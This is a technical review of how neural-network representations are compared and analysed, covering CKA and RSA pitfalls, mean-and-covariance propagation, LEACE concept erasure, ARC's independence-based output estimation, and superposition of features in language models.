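The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the readout is penalised for large weights, which makes small components harder to read. This may be realistic if large weights are a disadvantage for a brain or a network. Penalising the readout's activity instead leads to CCA. The second is that the targets are uncorrelated, which makes a random labelling of the photographs as likely as a sensible one. Real tasks usually assign similar labels to similar things, so a high average over arbitrary labellings doesn't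 guarantee agreement on the tasks that matter.

Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst cases over all targets of a given size. Reporting the worst case alongside CKA would have exposed the problem with network B.

Another measure, the Procrustes distance, is the difference that remains between two sets of responses after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average. The reverse holds only if the responses occupy few effective directions.

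### Deleting components that affect accuracy

If CKA gives little weight to the smaller principal components, deleting useful ones should not change it much. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, using the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. They deleted components, starting with the smallest, and trained linear classifiers on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They called a change detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERTs trained from different starting weights.

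| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%. By the time the change in CKA was detectable, the classifier had lost more than half of this 30-point advantage over guessing.

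The formula for CKA explains this. If a representation's components have variances λ, its CKA with a copy that keeps only some of them is

√(Σ_kept λ² / Σ_all λ²).

Suppose one component has variance 10 and twenty others have variance 1 each. The twenty hold two thirds of the total variance, but deleting them lowers CKA only to √(100/120), or 0.91. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), which proposes a rival measure, reports a similar result for an image classifier, where CKA showed a clear difference only after 99% of the components were deleted.

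CKA's defenders can reply that projection-weighted CCA is also sensitive to the wrong things. When Ding and colleagues used it to compare two BERTs, it rated each network's seventh layer as less similar to the other's seventh layer than to any other layer in its own network. Much of a layer may also differ between training runs. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the last hidden layer of their classifiers, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, the number of classes. A measure of what networks share should ignore the rest. But the film reviews show that the rest can contain information a task needs, so a high CKA is poor evidence that two networks are interchangeable.

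Ding and colleagues' larger benchmark compared each measure with differences in performance. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, but no measure did better than chance on one set of tests of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Moving a group of responses

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing useful has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied a set of responses, moved part of the copy in one direction and compared it with the original. In one test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000-dimensional space. The cubes didn't overlap, so a plane could separate them. Moving one cube away from the other preserved every distance within each cube, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2.

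They did the same with a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. They found planes that separated the classes in its last hidden layer with about 91% accuracy, then moved all the responses to one class in a direction that didn't cross the planes. CKA between the original and altered sets of responses fell almost to 0, although the same planes still classified over 90% of each set correctly.

Once a group has moved far enough, the table of products records little except which inputs moved. Davari and colleagues prove that, as the distance grows, CKA approaches

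(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖²/V) × √D.

Here ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller group, m is that group's mean response before the move, V is the average squared length of all responses, and D is the effective number of directions from the previous section. If the smaller group is a single input out of 10,000, its response has average length, and D = 25, the limit is about 0.0005. CKA gets close to this limit only when that response moves very far.

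Davari and colleagues then retrained a classifier to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen set of CKA scores between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all its layers look alike under CKA, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They also trained networks whose tables of CKA scores formed pictures of a goblin or a carrot, with at least 85.3% accuracy. In the network whose layers looked alike, retraining had moved some images of a single class far from the others, much as in their theorem.

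Davari and colleagues made these changes deliberately, and they acknowledge that some may not arise in many applications. They say they don't intend to discredit CKA or the research that uses it. Harvey and colleagues' result also helps defend CKA, because moving a class far away makes it much easier to read out with small weights. CKA responds to this real difference in the responses, even though the difference may not affect existing classifiers.

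A few inputs can also dominate CKA without anyone arranging it. Earlier studies found large blocks of similar layers in very wide or deep networks, and a later one traced the blocks to a few dominant images. In a ResNet, Davari and colleagues could remove the blocks with little change in accuracy. A low or high CKA between two networks is therefore worth checking without the most extreme inputs.

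### Similar tables from different properties

Two systems can produce matching tables of similarities even if they respond to different properties of the inputs. Suppose one system responds only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. If the shiny objects in the test set are also the round ones, such as balloons and light bulbs, both systems will treat the same pairs as similar.

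In an extreme case, Dujmović and colleagues trained one VGG-16 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the distances between its responses to the ten classes. They then added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, in a position that identified its class, and trained a second network on the altered photographs. They chose the ten positions so that classes far apart in the first network had pixels far apart in the picture.

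The second network relied entirely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly with it and at about chance without it. The first network did not use the pixel. But on photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was nearly as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel's positions were unrelated to the first network's distances.

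A repeat of the experiment used recordings from macaque IT and a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys' responses as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the photographs shown to the monkeys. A high score between a network and IT is therefore not enough to show that both use the same visual features.

Normal experiments don't use images with pixels placed like this, so the result shows that such a match is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary categories can produce a similar effect. Dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so systems that use different properties may still group the three the same way. Researchers can statistically remove the influence of a property they suspect, but not of one they haven't thought of.

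Changing the inputs is a better check. On images without the pixel, the RSA scores were low for every network that had learned to use it. An experimenter who suspects that shape and texture are confounded can likewise run the test with objects in which the two vary independently.

### Equally accurate, unequally represented

CKA and RSA would be safer to rely on if the properties that matter more for a network's outputs accounted for more of the variance in its responses. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by training networks to output several independent properties of each input separately. In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard property was whether four other entries contained an odd or even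 number of ones, the same kind of rule that defines Julesz's even texture.

The networks computed both properties perfectly on new inputs, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, while the network was learning the hard property. To check that the smaller signal affected the output, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with the hard property. This reversed the network's outputs for that property without changing its outputs for the easy one.

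A made-up example shows what this does to CKA. Suppose a network represents an easy property as ±3 on one unit and a hard property as ±1 on another, so their variances are 9 and 1. A second network with the same easy property and an unrelated hard one would have a CKA of 81/82, or 0.99, with the first. If the networks instead shared the hard property and had unrelated easy ones, CKA would be 1/82, or 0.01, although they would still have one of their two properties in common.

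Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of properties. Some networks looked more similar to networks that computed entirely different properties than to networks that computed the same ones.

Learning order causes part of the gap, since training a network on the hard property first narrowed it but didn't close it. *Representation biases* (2025), a later paper by Lampinen and others, adds that a network can represent a linear property in essentially one way, apart from linear transformations, but a nonlinear property in several nonequivalent ways. Variance spread over these alternatives doesn't show up as variance due to the property itself. Rare properties also accounted for less variance than common ones.

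The bias toward easily learned properties has exceptions. In ResNets that classified single objects, shape explained more of the variance in responses than colour did, although colour was easier to learn. With some training settings, the hard property explained slightly more variance in simple networks too. These exceptions make comparing networks harder, because a researcher can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

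One finding suggests that variance has some functional meaning, though. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy property. CKA may therefore indicate fairly well what a new readout will learn to use, even if it poorly describes what the original network computes.

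A possible remedy is to split the similarity table into separate dimensions instead of reducing it to one score. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) does this, then tests a hypothesis, such as whether a system distinguishes living from nonliving things, against the dimension that fits it best. On noisy data with known dimensions, this method detected the dimensions more reliably than RSA did. According to the paper, much of the advantage came from dimensions with little variance.

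### Same function, different activations

A network's outputs don't determine its hidden activations. Suppose we multiply the response of the second unit in network A by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The next layer receives the same sums, but the CKA between the old and new responses is only 0.34. Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden layers but different outputs if their last layers have different weights.

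*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that two-layer linear networks can be similar in function but not in representation, or the reverse, and supports this with simulations of nonlinear networks.

They also found the best recent argument for comparing representations. A network that has to keep working when noise disturbs its weights has far less freedom in how it represents its inputs, and must do so in a way specific to the task. The example suggests why, since the change makes the second unit's activations ten times as large, and a small error in an outgoing weight then has ten times the effect on the output. If brains and trained networks need to tolerate such errors, similar activations may reflect a shared solution and not just an accident of training.

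Trained networks can still differ because of their design. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) trained networks of several designs on the same tasks, and both CKA and a version of CCA grouped together networks of the same design. Harvey and colleagues cite this study as evidence that networks can solve a task with similar dynamics but different representational geometry.

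Some researchers have proposed comparing the information in activations instead of their geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Rotating or stretching a representation does not affect whether it meets this definition. But Kornblith and colleagues had already objected to comparing networks by mutual information alone, because if every layer of a network is invertible, every layer contains all the information in the input. The first and last layers would then count as equivalent even if a linear readout could identify the object only from the last.

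*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) compares networks by their "knowledge matrix", which lists how much each input value contributes to each class score. In a network with rectified units, each class score near almost any input is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If a class score near the input (2, 1) is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, the row for that class is (6, −2, 1), and its entries add up to the score, 5. Any two networks that compute the same function near that input have the same matrix there, unless the input is exactly at a point where either network's formula changes.

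Armenta also rescaled the units of trained image classifiers without changing their outputs, as in the example above. None of the eight standard similarity measures that returned a value gave the original and rescaled networks the score for exact equivalence. CCA in its original form would have, because invertible linear transformations don't change its score.

The knowledge matrix solves this problem by leaving out how the network organises its computation, but researchers often want to compare that organisation. The matrix is also not always a better summary than ordinary activations. When Armenta used it to detect images altered to fool a classifier, activations from the last hidden layer did better with five of six detectors.

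### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models get larger and better, their representations become more alike, even when one model learns from images and another from text. The evidence consists of similarity scores, so the dispute over the hypothesis is partly about how to compute those scores.

A high score means little without a baseline. If two layers have far more units than there are inputs and respond at random, all pairs of inputs are about equally far apart in both layers, and the ordinary version of CKA approaches 1. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which gives 900 chances of a high score if each model has 30 layers. They can correct for such effects by calibrating the score, for example by shuffling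 the inputs of one model and measuring how far the real score exceeds the scores after shuffling.

The choice of measure matters too. Neighbour overlap, one of the alternatives to CKA, counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Huh and colleagues also used a mixture of the two, which computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives its formula.

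Neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree because neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest. Taking the square root of every distance in a model leaves each input's neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a general version of this for CKA computed from distances. A consistent stretching or squeezing of the distances affects CKA directly, while small random differences between the models barely affect it. Two models could therefore have all their distances in the same order, and so have the same neighbours for every input, but still fail a test based on CKA.

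This matters for a rival "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which rests on a contrast between the trends in neighbour overlap and CKA after calibration. *From Plato to Aristotle* warns that the contrast can also depend on the calibration procedure, particularly on how it treats the maximum over layers. The contrast may therefore not be evidence that models converge on which things are alike but not on the overall layout.

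Local measures have the disadvantage of depending more on which photographs the researcher chooses. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA gave stable results with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, while a version that emphasises nearby inputs still varied slightly more with 30,000. A convincing case for convergence would need calibrated scores that rise with model quality on several sets of inputs, including sets in which obvious properties such as colour and topic do not predict one another.

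## Following means and covariances through a network

Substitution tests directly measure whether a network would behave differently if its inputs lost everything beyond a mean and a covariance, which a similarity score cannot show. In one such test, Fischer and colleagues worked out how each layer changes the mean and covariance of its input, so they could send these two statistics through a network in place of the images.

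### How a layer changes a mean and a covariance

Each layer in these networks first computes weighted sums of its inputs, z = Wx + b, and then applies the same nonlinear function to each sum. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ, then z has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, so the mean of z depends on the input distribution only through μ, and its covariance only through Σ.

The nonlinear function mixes the orders. Fischer and colleagues often used φ(z) = z + αz², with α = 0.5. The average of z² is the square of its mean plus its variance. If z has mean m and variance σ², its mean after this step is therefore

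m + α(m² + σ²),

and a difference in variance becomes a difference in mean. In one of their tasks, two inputs have mean 0 and variance 0.3 in both classes, but their covariance is 0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. A unit that adds the inputs has a variance of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. After the nonlinearity its mean is 0.55 or 0.05, so the next layer can separate the class means with a weighted sum.

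Higher orders enter through the covariance. For two sums with mean 0, the covariance after the nonlinearity is

⟨z₁z₂⟩ + α(⟨z₁²z₂⟩ + ⟨z₁z₂²⟩) + α²(⟨z₁²z₂²⟩ − ⟨z₁²⟩⟨z₂²⟩),

where angle brackets denote averages. The terms with α multiply three variables and those with α² multiply four. If the sums are Gaussian, the three-variable averages are 0 and the last bracket equals 2⟨z₁z₂⟩², so the old covariance determines the new one. Otherwise, third- and fourth-order statistics of the input affect the new covariance, and later layers can use them as second-order statistics.

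Sums of many weakly related terms are close to Gaussian. In a network with random weights, third-order departures from a Gaussian shrink as 1/√N and fourth-order ones as 1/N, where N is the number of units in the previous layer. The first layer can be an exception because it sums the data themselves, which may have only a few variables or strongly related ones, as in an image. Training can also coordinate the weights and make the Gaussian approximation inaccurate in later layers. Fischer and colleagues derive conditions under which the approximation still holds, but they rely on experiments to show that it is useful in practice.

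If training minimises the mean squared error, the mean and covariance of the outputs for each class are enough to calculate the error exactly. The average error for a class is the total variance of its outputs plus the squared distance between their mean and the target. Higher-order statistics earlier in the network can affect this error only by changing the mean or variance of the outputs.

### Classifying digits from their statistics

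Fischer and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST digits with fully connected networks that had one to four hidden layers of 100 units each. They trained the same design in three ways and tested each version on real digits.

| What the network received in training | Accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|
| Real digits | About 94% or more |
| Gaussian samples with each class's mean and covariance | About 2.4 points lower |
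| Only the means and covariances, passed from layer to layer | About 3.3 points lower |

The first drop comes from discarding higher-order pixel statistics, and the further 0.9 points come from treating the hidden layers as Gaussian too. This supports the claim that higher-order statistics matter mainly at the input. But a 3.3-point gap is sizeable because the ordinary networks have an error rate of only about 6%, so the gap increases errors by roughly half.

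The two classes in their task from the first section differ only in third-order and higher statistics. The task fits the same account, because only the first layer needed the third-order statistics.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the version trained on statistics was slightly more accurate (37.6%) than the one trained on images (34.8%). Fischer and colleagues suggest that this is because averages over all 50,000 training images are more accurate than those over batches of 100. The result is good evidence that these weak networks use little beyond means and covariances. But convolutional networks do far better than either version, so it gives little reason to think that a better classifier could do without other information.

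MNIST is also an unusually favourable case, because Gaussian samples with the right means and covariances already look like digits.

### Lower orders first

A network that ends up using higher-order statistics may learn lower-order ones first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found this in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on increasingly accurate synthetic approximations of the data. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real images as networks trained on the real images. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a similar progression in a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, which uses means and variances before third-order statistics improve it further.

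Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on synthetic ones. Their reason for expecting lower orders to come first is a Taylor expansion of the network's average loss, L. For one input variable x with mean μ, it is

⟨L(x)⟩ = L(μ) + ½L″(μ)⟨(x − μ)²⟩ + ⅙L‴(μ)⟨(x − μ)³⟩ + …

With inputs between 0 and 1, higher moments tend to be small, and the divisors 2, 6, 24 and so on grow quickly. The first few terms should therefore dominate until training changes the derivatives enough to make later terms important. This is a plausible motivation but not a proof, because the derivatives need not grow in that order.

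For the test images, they kept the chosen statistics of each class and made everything else as random as possible:

- To match first-order statistics, they drew every pixel independently from its own distribution of values in that class.
- To match second-order statistics, they drew Gaussian samples with the class's mean and covariance.
- To match third-order statistics as well, they adjusted a set of images step by step until the statistics agreed. They also kept every pixel within the permitted range and an estimate of the images' randomness as high as possible.

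Accuracy peaked earlier in training and at a lower level on the first-order images than on the second-order ones. On some datasets, networks early in training classified images with independent pixels more accurately than real ones. That accuracy later fell, often below chance, though it barely fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, probably because the synthetic images were already realistic. Fischer and colleagues' best evidence therefore comes from a dataset on which even a fully trained network can do well with low-order statistics.

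Belrose and colleagues also edited real images to have another class's mean and covariance while moving them as little as possible. If P is the original class and Q the new one, the edit for a single variable is

x → (σ_Q/σ_P)(x − μ_P) + μ_Q.

For whole images, the edit replaces the ratio of standard deviations with a matrix that also changes the covariances. After about 1,000 training steps, a convolutional network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class. Guessing would give 10%, and an edit with no effect would give much less. Low-order statistics had a strong influence on the network at that stage, but most edited images didn't receive the new label.

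Despite the later decline, trained networks could still use means and covariances in ordinary photographs. They could fail on Gaussian images because those images lack edges and shapes and look unlike anything in the training set.

### Random text with the right word pairs

For text, Belrose and colleagues built on their proof that the frequencies of token combinations are moments of lists of zeros and ones. A language model multiplies each list by a fixed matrix to produce an embedding, a vector of activations. This multiplication is linear, so two collections of text with the same combination frequencies up to order k also have the same embedding moments up to order k.

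The experiments tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many checkpoints saved during training. One kind of synthetic text consisted of tokens drawn independently at their usual frequencies. In another, each token's probability depended on the token before it, as each dot's brightness did in Julesz's Markov textures. No predictor can average below 2.89 bits per byte on the first kind of text or 2.04 on the second.

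The models' loss on both kinds fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. This resembles the rise and fall in the image classifiers. But the loss then fell again, apparently because the models had learned to adapt to unusual text as they read it. At around the same stage, the largest model began to have lower loss on later tokens in a passage than on earlier ones. Smaller models got worse again late in training, which the researchers suspect is a form of forgetting.

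A low loss at the end of training is therefore ambiguous, because the model might be working out from the previous 1,000 tokens that it is reading random word pairs, which a table of word pairs cannot do.

The text is also a looser match than the Gaussian images, which have the right covariance for every pair of pixels. A full second-order match would include pairs of words with a gap between them, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog". Belrose and colleagues included these pairs in their theorem but left them out of the experiments to save memory. The models' early success shows that neighbouring pairs are useful, but it doesn't test all second-order statistics.

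### Equal class means and linear readouts

Whether a linear readout can predict a class better than a constant depends only on the class means. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear readout can do so if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. "Better" means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers.

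The proof that equal means are enough takes one inequality. Let class c have probability p_c and mean activation μ_c, and let the readout be b + w·x. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

average loss ≥ Σ_c p_c L(b + w·μ_c, c).

If every μ_c is the same vector μ, the right-hand side is the loss from always predicting the constant b + w·μ, so the readout's loss can't be lower than that.

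Conversely, if two equally common classes have different means μ₁ and μ₂, some linear readout achieves a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant prediction. When the readout's weights are zero, the gradient of the loss is −(μ₁ − μ₂)/4, so a small step in the direction of μ₁ − μ₂ lowers the loss.

The class means are equal exactly when every activation has zero covariance with every class label. This condition is first-order in the activations within each class, but second-order if the label is treated as a variable.

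A nonlinear readout can still distinguish two classes with the same mean activation. Suppose an activation is always 0 in class A, while in class B it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 the rest. Both means are 0, but squaring the activation gives 0 for A and 1 or 9 for B, which separates the classes perfectly.

Even the unsquared activation is useful if we measure accuracy instead of the loss. Labeling everything above 0.5 as B and the rest as A correctly classifies every A and three quarters of the Bs. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss and treats a near miss and a huge one alike. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) raises the same problem for AUROC, which is 75% in this example. It also distinguishes equal means over the whole dataset from equal means within each category of the task. For example, the differences in means between women and men could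 have opposite signs among nurses and engineers and cancel overall.

*LEACE* uses the theorem to erase a concept. For two classes whose means differ by δ, and activations with overall mean μ and invertible covariance Σ, its edit is

x → x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

This edit removes exactly the difference δ between the two class means. Among edits that do this by only multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, it changes the activations least on average. When applied to BERT's representations of biographies, it reduced the accuracy of linear gender predictions to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

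A concept erased from one layer can reappear in later layers. If the activation in the example passes through z + 0.5z², its mean stays at 0 for class A but becomes 1.5 for class B, so a linear readout can distinguish the classes again. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept from each layer in turn, recomputing the next layer's activations after each erasure.

The researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several language models. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. The table shows the loss in bits per byte.

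| Model | No change | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

The models clearly depend on the directions that encode parts of speech. But after the edit, both Pythia models had a higher loss than the 2.66 that guessing from token frequencies alone would give on the same data, so the edit must have disrupted more than their knowledge of grammar. An older erasure method gave even higher losses, including 3.24 for LLaMA 7B, which the researchers attribute to collateral damage. For the same reason, the LEACE figures probably overestimate how much the models depend on these directions, though by less.

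When the substitution test was applied to one layer of BERT at a time, erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm in layer 11, although in the decoding test linear readouts identify parts of speech best in earlier layers.

The paper conjectures that general protection against nonlinear readers is infeasible without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose, and it doesn't claim to provide such protection. Its reason for hope about deep networks is the evidence that they encode many features linearly.

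### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, wants to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start by estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y when they know nothing about how X and Y are related. They revise the estimate if they find a relation.

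They illustrate the rule with a small logic circuit whose three inputs are fair coin tosses. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. Treating everything as independent gives each gate a probability of 3/8, so the estimate for the output is

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64,

or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree.

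The obvious improvement is to track correlations as well, but this can produce impossible answers. Suppose that three events each have a probability of 10% and no two can happen together. Every covariance is then 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01. The estimate that uses these covariances and assumes no further relation among the three events is

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1 × (−0.01) = −0.002,

a negative probability for all three happening at once. Christiano and colleagues report that their own estimator for circuits often gives values outside the range from 0 to 1. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, since cutting off the higher orders may leave a set of statistics that no probability distribution has.

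Assuming independence can also hide rare but important patterns. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls that start in random directions on the left half of a frictionless pool table. If the balls move independently, the chance that most are on the left approaches 50% exponentially fast. In reality, all 15 might happen to move almost parallel to the dividing line, never collide and stay on the left. That possibility makes the bias toward the left much larger, and it shrinks only as about 1/t¹⁵ with time t.

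### Propagating higher orders

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed a version that works for one class of networks. They extend Fischer and colleagues' approach from covariances to higher-order cumulants. A third-order cumulant is what remains of the average product of three variables after accounting for their means and covariances, and all cumulants above the second order are 0 for a Gaussian. The method has four steps:

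1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which here is Gaussian noise.
2. At each set of weighted sums, transform the cumulants up to a chosen order K with the weights.
3. At each nonlinearity, approximate the function with polynomials and calculate the new cumulants.
4. Continue to the last layer and report the mean.

With the same amount of computation, the best versions were more accurate than sampling on fully connected networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. Their mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and errors that are already small, the advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers only polynomial nonlinearities.

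The naive version of the method leaves out high powers of the covariance between units. This does little harm for two different units, which are only weakly correlated in a wide network. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so leaving out powers of it causes an error that remains as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle powers of a single unit separately. Without this and a related correction, making the network wider did not reduce the error.

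Depth is also a problem. With eight hidden layers, the methods that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K for L layers of n units, where K is the highest order tracked. If it grows that fast, doubling the depth at K = 4 would make the squared error 16 times as large. In narrow networks, tracking more orders can make the estimate worse.

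The most striking results concern rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated the chance that an output unit exceeded a threshold to within 30%, even when the chance was 100 times smaller than one in 5,695. For events that rare, sampling with the same budget is less accurate than guessing zero. The researchers hope to use such estimates to train networks to avoid rare catastrophic behaviour.

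Trained networks remain the main obstacle, because training creates the kind of coordination that the default rule ignores. Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees apply only to random weights. Fischer and colleagues did find covariances useful in small trained networks, so training does not always ruin the approximation. But an estimate that is good enough for classifying digits could still be badly wrong about the probability of a one-in-a-million failure, which may depend on many units acting together, like the 15 balls.

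### Blindness to higher orders

The 2026 preprint *Statistical Order in Representation Learning* presents a theorem that for any order r below K, some distributions agree in all statistics up to order r but differ at order K, and that no function of "interaction order" r can distinguish them.

Most of this follows from the definitions. A function has interaction order r if it is a sum of terms that each involve at most r variables. Its average is the sum of the averages of those terms, and statistics up to order r determine each one. So the function has the same average under any two distributions that agree up to order r. Parity rules produce such distributions, as in the three-variable example and Julesz's even texture.

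An equal average is weaker than it sounds, though. In the three-variable example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ averages 0 in both classes, but asking whether it is positive identifies the class 75% of the time. The reason is that this yes-or-no answer, written as ±1, equals

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

which contains a third-order term. The theorem survives only if the threshold counts towards the function's order.

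The same point undermines the preprint's claim to explain why convolutional networks rely on texture and fail to recognise shape. Every nonlinearity in a network can raise the interaction order. A small filter limits how far apart the pixels in a product can be, but not how many pixels it can include. A network with 2×2 windows could detect the even texture, a fourth-order pattern, but be unable to relate a dog's nose to its tail.

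The preprint's other two theorems also depend heavily on their assumptions. Under one, statistics up to order K are sufficient if the data come from the most random distribution with those statistics. In that distribution, an image's probability depends only on its statistics, so nothing else in the image can help identify the distribution's parameters. This is a standard property of such distributions, and it concerns the parameters that generate a texture, not the content of a particular picture. The other theorem bounds a predictor's error on new data by how far the K-order statistics have shifted, which helps only if the predictor depends on those statistics alone.

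In tests on black-and-white textures, classifiers given statistics below the order at which the textures differed stayed at chance, while those given statistics of the right order were always correct. Since the textures were built to differ at exactly that order, this mostly confirms that the construction worked. A more informative result is that the shift in K-order statistics had a correlation of 0.94 with how much worse a diffusion model did on new data. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it did not guarantee such a close relationship, and whether the relationship also holds for photographs or text is an open question.

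## Finding the features of a language model

The parity rules in the previous section are artificial, but low-order statistics also miss the feature directions of ordinary networks. Much research on how language models work assumes that a model represents a property, such as "this text is about finance", by a direction in activation space. Knowing that direction would let researchers read the property from an activation or change it. Covariance alone can't identify feature directions, because different sets of directions can produce the same covariance.

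### Why covariance leaves the directions open

Suppose a layer's activations x have mean μ and covariance Σ. Researchers often "whiten" them, which means subtracting the mean and rescaling:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

The covariance of z is the identity matrix I, so the variance is 1 in every direction and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. If Q is a rotation, the covariance of Qz is QIQᵀ = QQᵀ = I. Rotating the activations therefore leaves their mean and covariance unchanged, so these statistics can't distinguish the feature directions from any others.

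Before whitening, the principal components stand out as the directions of greatest variance, but they need not match the features. They are always perpendicular to one another, whether or not the features are, and the strongest component can be a mixture of several features.

Covariance doesn't reveal the number of features either. Suppose one network's activation is equally likely to be any of three unit vectors in the plane, 120° apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Another network's activation is equally likely to be any of four unit vectors 90° apart: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both networks have the same activation covariance, half the identity matrix, although the first has three features and the second has four.

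| Average of | Three vectors | Four vectors |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| x² and y² | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| xy | 0 | 0 |
| x³ | 1/4 | 0 |

The set of three vectors and the set of four both have mean zero and covariance ½I, so telling three features from four requires at least a third-order statistic. Third-order statistics also show which way the three vectors point, because rotating them by an angle θ changes the average of x³ to cos(3θ)/4. For the four vectors, every third-order average is 0 at any angle. Their orientation first affects the fourth-order averages, where a 45° rotation lowers the average of x⁴ from 1/2 to 1/4.

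With more features, telling two sets apart can require statistics of even higher order. The statistics of n evenly spaced unit vectors on a circle match those of points spread uniformly around it at every order below n, so sets of five and six vectors first differ at order five.

### More features than dimensions

Three features in a plane are a small example of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It describes an activation as

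x = Σ_j a_j f_j,

where f_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is its strength, which is 0 for most features at any one time.

With three features in two dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere. If only the first feature is active, the dot products of its vector with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Rectified units replace the negative values with zero, which gives the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are active together, the results are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so both strengths are too low. If all three are active, their vectors add up to zero, and so all three results are 0. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

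In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report that the sum of a vision transformer's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball was close to its activations for a picture of both. They report that ten further examples supported this for activations, but not for pixels. This is evidence that features combine by addition, but not that the model has more features than dimensions.

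Klindt and colleagues also describe a theory in which a network trained to classify inputs learns the underlying features up to a linear transformation. The theory assumes that training reaches the best possible solution and that every feature matters for the task. These assumptions leave the linear transformation unknown, so Klindt and colleagues rely on sparsity, the assumption that most features are inactive, to determine it.

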